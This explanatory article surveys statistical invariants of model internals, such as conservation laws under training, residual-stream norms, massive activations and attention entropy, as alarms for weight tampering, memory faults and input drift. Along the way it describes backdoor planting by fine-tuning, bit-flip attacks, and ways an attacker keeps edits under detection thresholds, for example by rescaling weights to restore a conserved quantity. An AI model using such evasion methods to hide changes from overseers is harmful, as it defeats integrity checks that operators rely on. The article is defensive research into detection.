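# Using Statistical Invariants of Model Internals to Detect Tampering, Corruption and Drift

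## What is an invariant of a model's internals, and how does it become an alarm?

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, together with a recipe for combining them with an input. The sizes of the network's internal vectors at each layer, or the spread of values in each of its matrices, usually form a characteristic pattern that changes little from one ordinary input to the next. An invariant is a quantity like these that stays fixed, or within a known range, as long as the model is intact and working normally. When it leaves that range, something may be wrong. Engineers and security researchers hope to use such departures to detect that somebody has altered a model, that a memory fault has damaged it, or that its inputs no longer resemble the ones it was built for.

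### Inside a language model

The numbers in the list are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes the finished model as one configuration of billions of these values. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. The weights stay the same whatever a user types, but for every input the model computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output.

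Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles on how transformers work internally, describes each block of the stack as an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. An MLP layer is essentially two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Both layers read from the residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole network, and add their results back to it. The attention layer moves information between tokens. Each attention head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens, in shares that sum to one, and draws information from each token in proportion to its share.

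Several of the statistics that researchers monitor come from this layout. A norm profile lists, in order, the length of the residual stream vector after each layer or the size of each weight matrix. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is zero when all the attention falls on one token and highest when every token gets an equal share. The spectrum of a weight matrix is its set of singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions.

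Developers seldom train a large model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune an existing one by training it further on a smaller body of data. They also quantize models (store each weight in, say, 4 bits instead of 16), prune them (set many weights to zero) and merge them (combine the weights of several). These legitimate practices all change the weights, which is most of the difficulty in building an alarm that goes off only for illegitimate changes.

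### Exact, derived and observed invariants

Some invariants hold by construction. Suppose an engineer stores the sum of every column beside a weight matrix. If one entry later changes, its column no longer adds up. This is a checksum, and it works on any table of numbers, whether or not a network ever learned them. Its weakness is just as plain: two changes that cancel within a column leave the sum as it was. (Versions of the same idea can check a matrix product while the model runs.)

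Other invariants follow from the equations of training. For certain networks, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, provably keeps some combination of the weights in neighbouring layers constant. This result is guaranteed only when the network and the training steps meet the proof's assumptions.

Most of the quantities people propose to monitor are empirical invariants, meaning that they have held when measured but have not been proved. Thakur and Khoury (2026) studied one in *Training Leaves Traces*. The product of an MLP layer's input and output matrices has an unusually large trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) for its overall size. Using this pattern alone, they matched each layer's input matrix with its output matrix without error in six families of language models. A network they trained without a residual stream did not show the pattern. They offer an explanation, which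 they call plausible rather than proven.

Independently trained models all share the large trace, so it is useless for telling them apart. As a test of whether two models have a common ancestor, it did somewhat worse than guessing. A property that all healthy transformers share may reveal severe damage, but not the replacement of one healthy transformer with another. To detect a replacement, a monitor needs a quantity specific to that model.

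The meaning of an alarm also depends on which kind of invariant failed. A wrong checksum means that the data changed or the checksum was computed incorrectly. A drifting norm profile means only that the model or its input differs from those measured earlier, which may have an innocent explanation.

### Tampering, corruption and shift

Tampering is a deliberate change to a model's weights that its user did not approve. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes a scenario in which an attacker downloads an open model, fine-tunes it to plant a backdoor, and uploads the result under a similar name. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Such fine-tuning typically changes many weights slightly, so the norms and spectra of the affected matrices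 may shift a little. The activations may shift a great deal, but perhaps only on inputs that contain the trigger, and the defender does not have the trigger. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no real-world hidden-trigger attacks, and they had found no coordinated campaign when they tested models from public repositories. The evidence on detection therefore comes almost entirely from models that researchers poisoned themselves.

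Weight corruption is a change to stored weights caused by a memory fault, a flipped bit or a damaged file. Its effect on a statistic depends on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format, turning the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights with a typical size of 0.01 has a norm of about 41, and this one flip raises it to about 657. A flip in the lowest bit changes the weight by at most a tenth of a percent, and the norm barely changes. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed how much harm a flip in the top exponent bit can do. They flipped single bits in the weights of five image-recognition models by reading certain rows of a graphics card's memory so rapidly that neighbouring cells leaked charge, and accuracy fell by 56% to 80%. The card's error correction was off and the flips were deliberate,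 but a chance flip in the same place would do the same damage.

In distribution shift, the model stays the same but its inputs change, as when a system tuned on customer letters starts to receive source code. Statistics of the weights therefore stay the same, but activation norms and attention entropies can change. Because activations depend on both the weights and the inputs, an unusual activation could come from a change in either. An operator can distinguish the two by keeping a fixed set of test inputs. If the activations on those inputs have changed, the cause is in the model or the hardware or software that runs it.

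### The parts of a detector

To turn an invariant into an alarm, an operator needs a statistic (a number computed from weights or activations) and a reference, such as a trusted checkpoint or a record of normal running. The operator also needs a null distribution, which describes the values the statistic takes when nothing is wrong. The operator then sets a threshold for how unusual a value can be before it triggers the alarm.

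Suppose the operator records the length of the residual stream after layer 20 on 1,000 ordinary inputs. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is 2. The operator sets the alarm at three standard deviations, so it goes off below 44 or above 56. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 27 ordinary inputs in 10,000 will set it off anyway. That share, 0.27%, is the false-positive rate. Now somebody substitutes a tampered copy whose lengths average 55, with the same spread. Only 31% of inputs to that copy produce a length above 56. With the alarm at two standard deviations the operator would catch 69%, and pay for it with a false-positive rate of 4.6%. (When real tampering is rare, a rate like that makes nearly every alarm a false one.)

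A better option here is to change the statistic to the average length over 25 independent inputs. This average has a standard deviation of only 0.4, so the tampered copy lies more than twelve standard deviations from the expected value and the alarm is practically certain to fire. This works because the tampering affects every input. Averaging would hide a backdoor that activates only when its trigger appears.

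Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For single inputs in the example above, the AUROC is 0.96, even though the detector misses more than two-thirds of the bad cases at the stricter threshold. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the cases, so an operator deciding when to take a model out of service still has to choose a threshold. Reese and colleagues at first graded the detectors in their programme with a measure that penalizes confident wrong probabilities very heavily, and the competing teams spent much of their effort adjusting and clipping their probabilities. They came to prefer AUROC because grading by it removed that distraction.

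Detectors commonly watch many quantities at once, and the quantities tend to move together. Suppose the length after layer 21 averages 52, also with a standard deviation of 2, and that the two lengths have a correlation of 0.9. A reading of 53 and 55 is unremarkable, since both are high together. A reading of 53 and 49 is very strange, although each number alone is only one and a half standard deviations from its mean. Mahalanobis distance captures the difference. It is the distance from the average, measured in units of the normal variation in each direction:

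D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the reading, μ the average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how they vary together. The reading of 53 and 55 has a distance of about 1.5, and the reading of 53 and 49 a distance of about 6.7.

What counts as "nothing wrong" depends on the question. Thakur and Khoury tested whether two checkpoints have a common ancestor, so their null distribution consists of scores between the reference and models that other people trained independently. They call a suspect related if it scores higher than all of those models. With n independent models, an unrelated suspect has at most a one in n + 1 chance of doing so, provided it is a random draw from the same population. They had seven such models for Meta's LLaMA-2, so they can only guarantee that the chance of a false positive is at most one in eight. The scores look far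 more convincing than that guarantee, since the unrelated models reached at most 0.0004, while three documented descendants scored between 0.336 and 0.996.

### Why not simply compare hashes?

Cryptographic hash functions offer a way to detect any change to a file. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of practically any length into a 256-bit digest. According to the US government's specification, NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), any change to the file will with very high probability give a different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use digests to sign a model. The publisher lists every file in the model with its digest and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the list.

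To check that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released, verifying its cryptographic signature is better than any statistical test. It requires no estimate of a null distribution and has no threshold for an attacker to stay under. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, advises users to verify a model straight after download and again just before loading it into memory. The guide also explains that verification only detects changes made after signing, and does not show that the model performs well or is robust. If an insider alters the weights before signing, the altered model will still have a valid signature.

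An approved update such as fine-tuning changes a model's hash completely, but so would changing the last bit of one weight. Even a transformation that leaves every output the same, such as reordering hidden units, changes the hash. CoSAI asks for a new signature on every derived model, which establishes who made the update. Checking whether the update did anything besides what it was meant to do requires knowing the size and location of the change, and the hash carries no information about either.

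Quantized copies raise the same problem on a large scale. People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantized copies, usually made by a third party, but the developer's signature covers the original weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in GGUF, a popular file format for local use. Users could try to check a copy by repeating the quantization and comparing digests, but they would need to know the build environment, which none of the repositories recorded. The digests can also differ without any tampering. An Apple machine and a Linux machine produced different bytes from identical weights in three of the four formats tested, because their compilers round a combined multiplication and addition differently.

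Liu and Tsai then built a statistical detector to test whether it could separate this harmless variation from tampering. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rounding differences changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weight's matrix. An attacker who shifts a 4-bit weight by one step changes it by about 0.27 standard deviations. They therefore measured the share of weights that differed from the verifier's own rebuild by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Across five pairs of build environments, this share reached at most 0.19% in honest copies, so they used that value as the threshold. The detector passed one further honest copy and flagged every model in which random one-step edits had changed at least 0.2% of the weights.

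Five pairs from one model family make a thin null distribution, and the absence of false alarms on those five is true by definition. The larger problem is that about two million edits fit under the threshold, and more fit with every additional build environment that a verifier has to tolerate. Liu and Tsai needed far fewer to make the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". They edited the row of numbers that represents a single word and kept each edit within 0.1 standard deviations, and none of their statistics detected the change. They recommend making the hash usable again. One compiler setting brought the two machines into exact agreement on all four formats with a negligible loss of quality, and after that any edit changes the digest.

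A merged model likewise has a digest that matches none of its parents'. Some researchers have tried tolerant hashes as a compromise. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) gives each model a short code and treats two models as a match if their codes differ in fewer than a set share of bits, so a fine-tuned copy should still match its original. Although it is called a hash, this is a statistic with a threshold, and an attacker can try to stay below the threshold.

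Faults can also occur after loading. *SILK* (2026), a design for chips that run low-bit models, starts from the observation that weights and activations keep moving through memory during use, where they can change after the load-time check. Hashing can detect some of these changes. Servers often keep intermediate results for a passage of text that many requests share, and *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes storing a digest with each block of these results, recomputing it at every reuse, and discarding the block if the two digests differ. This works because the block should not change. The weights in memory should not change either, so an operator could rehash them from time to time, though this requires reading them all again. The correct values of new activations are not known in advance, so there is no digest to compare them with, and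 the operator has to rely on a normal range or a checksum built into the arithmetic.

A hash also needs an original to compare against, so it can't be used when nobody knows which model a checkpoint came from or when the trusted version is unavailable. Statistical detection is harder without the original too. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when the suspect models came from one known clean source, because a detector could examine the difference directly. But a statistic can at least use other clean models as its reference.

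The hash cannot detect distribution shift, because the inputs change while the file and its digest stay the same.

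## Does training conserve any quantity across layers?

Training conserves certain quantities across layers in simple networks, as long as it takes very small steps. Gradient descent calculates how fast the loss (the measure of a model's errors) would rise if each weight increased, then subtracts that rate times a step size η from the weight. With infinitely small steps, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow, which keeps certain combinations of the weights in neighbouring matrices exactly constant. If one of these combinations changes, something other than gradient flow has altered the weights, so they look useful for triggering an alarm.

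### The law for two weights

Take a network with only two weights, f(x) = w2·w1·x. The loss depends on the weights only through their product, w2·w1. Let r be the derivative of the loss with respect to that product. By the chain rule, the loss changes with w1 at the rate r·w2 and with w2 at the rate r·w1, so under gradient flow

dw1/dt = −r·w2 and dw2/dt = −r·w1

Therefore w1² and w2² both change at the rate −2r·w1·w2, so their difference, q = w1² − w2², never changes. A network that starts at w1 = 2 and w2 = 1 has q = 3 and can only move along the curve w1² − w2² = 3.

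A real training step has a definite size. It replaces w1 by w1 − ηr·w2 and w2 by w2 − ηr·w1. Squaring and subtracting gives

new q = (1 − η²r²) × old q

With r = 1 and η = 0.1, the step takes the weights to 1.9 and 0.8, and q falls from 3 to 2.97. This drift is proportional to η², so a step size ten times smaller would make it a hundred times smaller.

### Matrices, ReLU units and attention heads

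The same calculation works for whole matrices. In a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W2·W1·x, let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product W2·W1. Gradient flow then gives

dW1/dt = −W2ᵀG and dW2/dt = −GW1ᵀ

and so

d(W1W1ᵀ)/dt = −W2ᵀGW1ᵀ − W1GᵀW2 = d(W2ᵀW2)/dt

The matrix W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 therefore stays constant. Each diagonal entry is, for one hidden unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus the squared length of its outgoing weights. Each off-diagonal entry is, for a pair of hidden units, the inner product of their incoming weights minus the inner product of their outgoing weights. In deeper linear networks the law holds for every neighbouring pair of weight matrices, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) sets out.

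The conservation law comes from a symmetry. Doubling w1 and halving w2 doesn't change their product, so the loss is flat in that direction and gradient flow never moves the weights along it. In a linear network, any invertible matrix S gives a similar symmetry, because replacing W1 with SW1 and W2 with W2S⁻¹ doesn't change any output.

Most networks put a nonlinear function between the two matrices, which removes much of the symmetry. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Scaling a unit by a positive factor has the same effect before ReLU as after it, since ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), but this isn't true of mixing units. As a result, only the diagonal entries are still conserved, one for each hidden unit. Adding them up gives a cruder law for the whole layer, that the difference between the squared norms of two neighbouring weight matrices is constant. *Conservation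 Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) derives this law directly from the rescaling symmetry.

An attention head has no nonlinear function between its query matrix Q and its key matrix K. The head uses them to score how relevant one token is to another, and the scores depend only on the product QᵀK. Q and K therefore act like two layers of a linear network, and QQᵀ − KKᵀ is constant. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head reads from a token and writes back, follow the same law.

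The link between symmetries and conserved quantities in gradient flow resembles Noether's theorem, which derives a conserved quantity from every continuous symmetry of a physical system. In gradient flow, however, some symmetries yield no conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, analyse a linear network with two hidden units, which has four independent symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. Rotating the two units into each other is a symmetry that yields no law. A symmetry yields a law only if the direction in which it moves the weights is the gradient of some function of the weights, and no such function exists for the rotation.

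### Which laws exist, and is the list complete?

A defender would want to know whether any conserved quantities remain undiscovered, and *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) answers this for two-layer networks. The paper defines a conservation law as a function of the weights that gradient flow preserves for every starting point and every dataset. Each dataset pushes the weights in some direction, and a conserved function cannot change along any of these directions, or along any further direction the weights can reach by alternating between pushes. The number of independent laws is the number of weights minus the number of independent reachable directions. In the two-weight network, every dataset pushes along (w2, w1) or its opposite, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 law.

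By this count, the known conservation laws for two-layer linear and ReLU networks are the only ones, apart from degenerate settings of the weights. These laws only partly constrain the weights. A ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has two million weights and 1,000 laws, while a linear network of the same size has 500,500 laws. For deeper networks, Marcotte and colleagues left open whether the known laws are the only ones, though their numerical checks found no others.

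Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, extended the theory to networks with a residual stream. Adding a block's output back to its input leaves the block's laws as they were, and any law that involves only one block's weights is a law of that block taken alone. They also looked for a law linking the last matrix of one block to the first matrix of the next, and proved that in one class of residual networks there is none. So the conserved quantities tie together matrices inside a block, and the blocks themselves go their own ways. (The proof that the listed laws generate all the others had a gap, which Nguyen and Montúfar found and repaired.)

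The 2025 proof of completeness for attention covered a single head. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) extended it to several heads and then studied the components of current language models, which have fewer conservation laws. Many transformers have replaced ReLU with the smooth functions GELU and SiLU. Doubling the input to either function does not exactly double its output, so the rescaling symmetry fails, and Tran and colleagues prove that an MLP layer built on either has no conservation laws.

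Many recent models use a SwiGLU layer, which has three matrices. Two are applied to the input, and one of the results passes through SiLU before the two are multiplied entry by entry. The third matrix maps this product to the output. Each hidden unit still has a conservation law, which relates its weights in the output matrix to its weights in the input matrix whose result skips SiLU. No such law covers the other input matrix, which holds a third of the layer's weights.

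Rotary position encoding also removes most of an attention head's query-key conservation laws. It encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates through angles that depend on that position. For each pair, only the difference between the squared norms of the query and key weights remains constant during training. A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 64 independent query-key laws instead of 8,256. The laws for its value and output matrices don't change.

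Neither paper's completeness proofs cover layer normalization, the rescaling of the residual stream that nearly every transformer applies between blocks, so it remains open whether a full transformer has extra conservation laws. The laws inside a block hold either way, because the symmetries behind them don't change the block's output.

### How real training erodes the laws

Plain gradient descent with a small step size η nearly conserves the difference between two layers' squared norms. Medeiros shows that each step changes this difference by exactly η² times the difference between the layers' squared gradient norms. In small ReLU networks, the measured drift was below 0.003% when the steps were tiny. Over whole training runs, the drift scaled roughly as η^1.1 to η^1.6, depending on the network and the loss. The exponent is below 2 because larger steps finish training sooner, and the drift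 stops once the gradients have died away.

Training on random batches of data makes little difference. Marcotte and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay bounded, the expected drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the step size squared. They checked this in 50-step training runs on an image classifier, ResNet-18, and a small transformer that rated film reviews. Tran and colleagues ran longer tests, including 15,000 steps on text from Wikipedia, and found the same scaling. As a control, they tracked quantities that are not expected to be conserved, such as the sum of the query and key terms instead of their difference, and these changed much more. However, their language models were only 192 numbers wide, and both groups switched off weight decay.

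Marcotte and colleagues show that if a classifier ends with a softmax, as most do, plain gradient descent preserves the sum of each column of its final weight matrix. This is because a softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that stay the same when a constant is added to every score. The sum contains no squares, so the η² error never arises, and a step of any size preserves the sum up to rounding. The same law holds for a language model that picks the next token through a softmax, unless it also uses the final matrix to embed input tokens.

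Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also shrinks q. Under gradient flow with a constant decay rate λ, q is multiplied by e^(−2λt), where t is the step size times the number of steps. Marcotte and colleagues prove that correcting for this shrinkage recovers the original conservation law. With λ = 0.1, a step size of 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, q ends at about 0.25% of its starting value, so a long run with weight decay tends towards balance, with q near zero for every unit. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) had earlier derived equations that account for weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite steps together. For one image classifier, VGG-16, these equations describe how 12,751 combinations of weights change during training.

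Large steps violate conservation more. Hofmann (*The Map Behind the Flow*, 2026) notes that developers routinely train at or beyond the step size at which gradient descent begins to overshoot and oscillate instead of settling smoothly, a regime called the edge of stability. The oscillations push neighbouring layers towards balance. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, 2026) simulated the two-weight network in this regime and saw q change by an amount comparable to its starting value. If the oscillations die out before the two weights are balanced, q stays at the value it has reached.

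For language models, the most serious obstacle is that developers commonly train them with Adam or one of its close relatives. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every weight moves by roughly the same amount. In the two-weight example, both gradients are positive, and an Adam-like step of 0.1 takes the weights to 1.9 and 0.9. This lowers q from 3 to 2.8, nearly seven times the drift of the ordinary step. Smaller steps do not help, because the error per step is proportional to η and covering the same distance takes proportionally more steps.

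Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In a linear network with only two weights, w1 and w2, this optimizer conserves |w1| − |w2| instead of q. They found no conserved quantity in any of the larger linear networks they tested numerically.

### What an alarm on q would catch

Suppose an operator records q = 3 for the two-weight network and checks it again later. A memory fault that flips the lowest exponent bit of w1 turns 2 into 4, and q rises to 15. A fault that flips the sign bit instead turns 2 into −2, which reverses the sign of every output but leaves q at 3.

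Larger linear networks are better protected, because reversing the sign of one weight usually changes the off-diagonal entries. In ReLU networks only the diagonal is conserved, and a reversed sign doesn't change it. A reversed sign in the query or key matrices of a model with rotary encoding also leaves the conserved quantities unchanged. Small changes to a weight are hard to detect too. If a unit has 4,096 incoming weights of about 0.01, its squared incoming length is about 0.41, and doubling one of those weights adds 0.0003. An operator could detect that change only if ordinary drift were smaller.

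Checking q cannot detect malicious fine-tuning, because the conservation laws hold for every dataset, including an attacker's. Suppose an attacker wants the network to return −2x instead of 2x, and trains it by gradient flow on the loss ½(w1·w2 + 2)². The weights move along the curve from (2, 1), through (1.73, 0), to (2, −1), and q equals 3 at every point on the way. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 would leave q at about 2.993. Honest fine-tuning produces the same kind of drift, so no threshold on q separates the two. If the attacker uses Adam, q does move, but it also moves when an honest developer uses Adam, so an alarm would be responding to the choice of optimizer.

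Editing weights directly can break the conservation law, but an attacker who knows about the check can easily restore q. Suppose the attacker changes w1 from 2 to 4, which doubles the output and raises q to 15. Rescaling the pair to about 2.40 and 1.66 keeps the new product of 4 and brings q back to 3. The same rescaling works on each unit of a ReLU network that has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. Rescaling can also change q without changing any output. Doubling w1 and halving w2 in the original network, for example, raises q to 15.75. Engineers sometimes shift scale between layers like this for harmless reasons, such as preparing a model for quantization, and the check can flag those changes too.

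For a finished file that should not change, a hash is simpler and stricter than a check on q. Checking q could help only while the weights are legitimately changing, for instance between two checkpoints of a run that uses plain gradient descent with small steps. If one unit's balance jumps between those checkpoints while its neighbours' balances stay steady, a fault or an edit is a likely cause. Some systems test similar rules during training. The experiments described above tested how well the laws hold in undisturbed training, but not how often an alarm based on them would miss a real change or go off without one.

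## Which norms, entropies and spectra are steady in trained language models?

The conservation laws mostly fail in language models, so a monitor has to rely on empirical invariants. Researchers have measured the lengths of residual stream vectors, the spread of attention and the spectra of weight matrices in enough detail to show which hold steady and under what conditions.

### How the residual stream grows

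Most current language models use a "pre-norm" design, in which each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this as

new h = h + F(RMSNorm(h)), with RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where h is the stream's vector for one token, d the number of entries in it, ‖h‖ its length, and F an attention or MLP layer. RMSNorm gives every vector the length √d, so a block reads inputs of the same size however long the stream has become. Nothing normalizes the stream itself. When a block adds an update f, the squared length becomes

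‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2⟨h, f⟩ + ‖f‖²

If the updates point in unrelated directions, the middle term averages out to zero, and L updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length about √L, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows. So 64 updates give a length of about 8, compared with 64 if they all pointed the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth can be nearly that fast early in training, when the layers' outputs roughly line up with the original token vector.

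The growth varies between finished models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the length increases by a factor of 4.3 across the layers analysed in GPT-2 small (an old model), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the layers' updates become much smaller relative to the stream near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers.

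*LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several ways to restrain this growth, such as shrinking each block's normalized input by a factor that depends on the block's depth, or normalizing each block's output. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth*, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of models designed to be insensitive to the norm. A norm profile measured on one design therefore can't show what is healthy in another.

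For one model at one layer, the vector's length varies little between similar prompts. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 40 prompts each. Averaged over layers, the standard deviation of the length was 2.3% to 3.6% of its mean, slightly below the 4% assumed in the earlier detector example. This spread shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√d as model width d increased. The same scaling holds for vectors with many independent entries, but the measured spread was two to three times what independence would give.

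Those 40 prompts came from the least varied of the study's prompt sets, and the lengths would probably vary more over a day of mixed traffic. Guda also argues that prompts differ mainly in the direction of their vectors. An alarm based only on length would therefore raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss tampering that changed the vectors' direction but not their length.

### Norms rise when a model reasons

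The length also depends on what the model is doing. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (*The Tell-Tale Norm*, ICML 2026) had models answer the same questions with and without written reasoning. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. This separate network breaks an activation vector down into a few active features from a large dictionary. They labelled the features most strongly tied to written reasoning as reasoning features.

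Across the layers of three Qwen3 models and LLaMA3-8B, the rank correlation between vector length and the activity of these features was 0.84 to 0.88. Both stay low through the early and middle layers and rise in roughly the last quarter. Any two quantities that rise near the end of a network will correlate this way, so a direct comparison at one layer is better evidence. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the vectors stayed longer throughout when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered straight away. Shrinking the long vectors to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of Qwen3-14B's layers reduced accuracy far more than shrinking an equal share of vectors chosen at random.

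Switching on a reasoning mode can therefore raise the norm profile of a healthy model. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that a norm that counted as high on school-level mathematics could count as low on harder science questions, so they gave up on a fixed cutoff. Instead, they look for peaks within a single response, defined as norms at least 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. This rule adapts to the task, but it cannot detect a fault that raises every norm in the response by the same factor, because the quartiles rise by that factor too.

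### The first token

In the middle layers of most pre-norm models, the first token's vector is far longer than the others. Nearly all of the extra length comes from a few entries, called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes work from 2024 that found these entries keep nearly constant values, sit at fixed positions in the vector, and appear mostly on the first token or on delimiters such as full stops. Another 2024 finding was the attention sink, an early token that carries little information but receives a large share of many heads' attention.

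Sun and colleagues traced how the two arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the huge values into the residual stream, the middle blocks leave them there, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and MLP layers are counted separately, the values appear at block 4 and vanish at block 62. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a direction that one MLP layer amplifies strongly. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

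RMSNorm then divides the vector by its huge length, which leaves only the few massive entries noticeable. These entries keep nearly the same ratios in every text, so later attention heads always receive nearly the same vector at that position. Many heads use the position as a sink, a default place to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

This makes the first token one of the steadiest things to monitor. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems and found that the norm of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The jump occurred at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M, and the patterns were very similar on code, prose and harder mathematics. The strength of the attention sinks was less steady, as the share of heads that gave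 the first token at least 30% of their attention varied with the prompt.

Damage in certain places would be easy to notice. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first MLP layer of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token, that token's vector was no more than twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, and the share of sink heads fell from at least 85% to zero.

A lack of massive activations does not always indicate damage. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different settings. Adding a normalization step to each block's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the proportion of sinks barely changed (46.0% against 44.7%) and the model predicted text slightly better. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also suppressed massive activations and kept the sinks, by changing how training signals pass through the attention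 layer. A model trained with massive activations seems to come to depend on them for its sinks, but models can apparently learn to form sinks without them. The training recipe also affects the size of these activations, as switching off weight decay raised the largest to 12,275.

Some released models are exceptions. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for every token and creates the disparity by shortening all but the first. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each head a learned option to attend to nothing, yet they still develop massive activations.

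An operator should record the length of the first token's vector separately. If that vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the 99 that follow, it contributes 91% of the average length, and a fault that made every other vector 50% longer would raise the average by only 4.5%.

### Attention entropy

For one head and one token, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the shares of attention that go to each available token. The attention entropy is

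H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

If four tokens each have a share of 0.25, H = ln 4 = 1.386 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the shares are 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, the first token adds 0.058 and the others add 0.078 each, so H is about 0.29. The maximum for n tokens is ln n, which rises from 1.386 for four tokens to 6.24 for 512, so a monitor has to compare texts of equal length or divide H by ln n. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy rose during generation in every model tested, and the growing number of tokens may account for some of that rise.

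Attention heads differ greatly in how steady their entropy is. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) separates rigid heads, whose entropy always stays below a tiny value such as 0.00001, from dynamic heads, whose entropy changes from one token to the next. A rigid head would be convenient to monitor because any noticeable spread in its attention would be abnormal, but an average over all heads would hide that spread.

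A given model's entropy profile across layers appears to be fairly reproducible. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran several small models on Wikipedia text. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, entropy was lowest at layer 3 (0.91 nats) and peaked at layer 8 (2.25 nats). *Entropy and Attention Dynamics* tested a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA on a set of questions instead and also found low entropy at layers 2 and 3 and high entropy at layers 7 to 10, although the values differed.

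No single profile of entropy across layers fits all models. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found the same sequence of falls and rises across 11 tasks in three open models, and describes it as an intrinsic characteristic of the architecture. But Dangal and Shakya measured a steady decline in OPT-1.3B, an older model, from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also found declining entropy in selected cases, and warns against drawing general conclusions about architecture from them. The stability across tasks is more useful for monitoring, because a monitor needs only the profile of its own model.

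Nobody has shown a relation between attention entropy and vector length that holds across models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that jumps in the first token's length tend to precede an increase in sink heads at the next layer, but the correlation was moderate (0.58) and varied between models (standard deviation 0.25). Zhang, Ding and colleagues compared attention entropy with their reasoning features, which track vector length closely. The correlation was between −0.51 and −0.54 in the three Qwen3 models and 0.02 in LLaMA3-8B.

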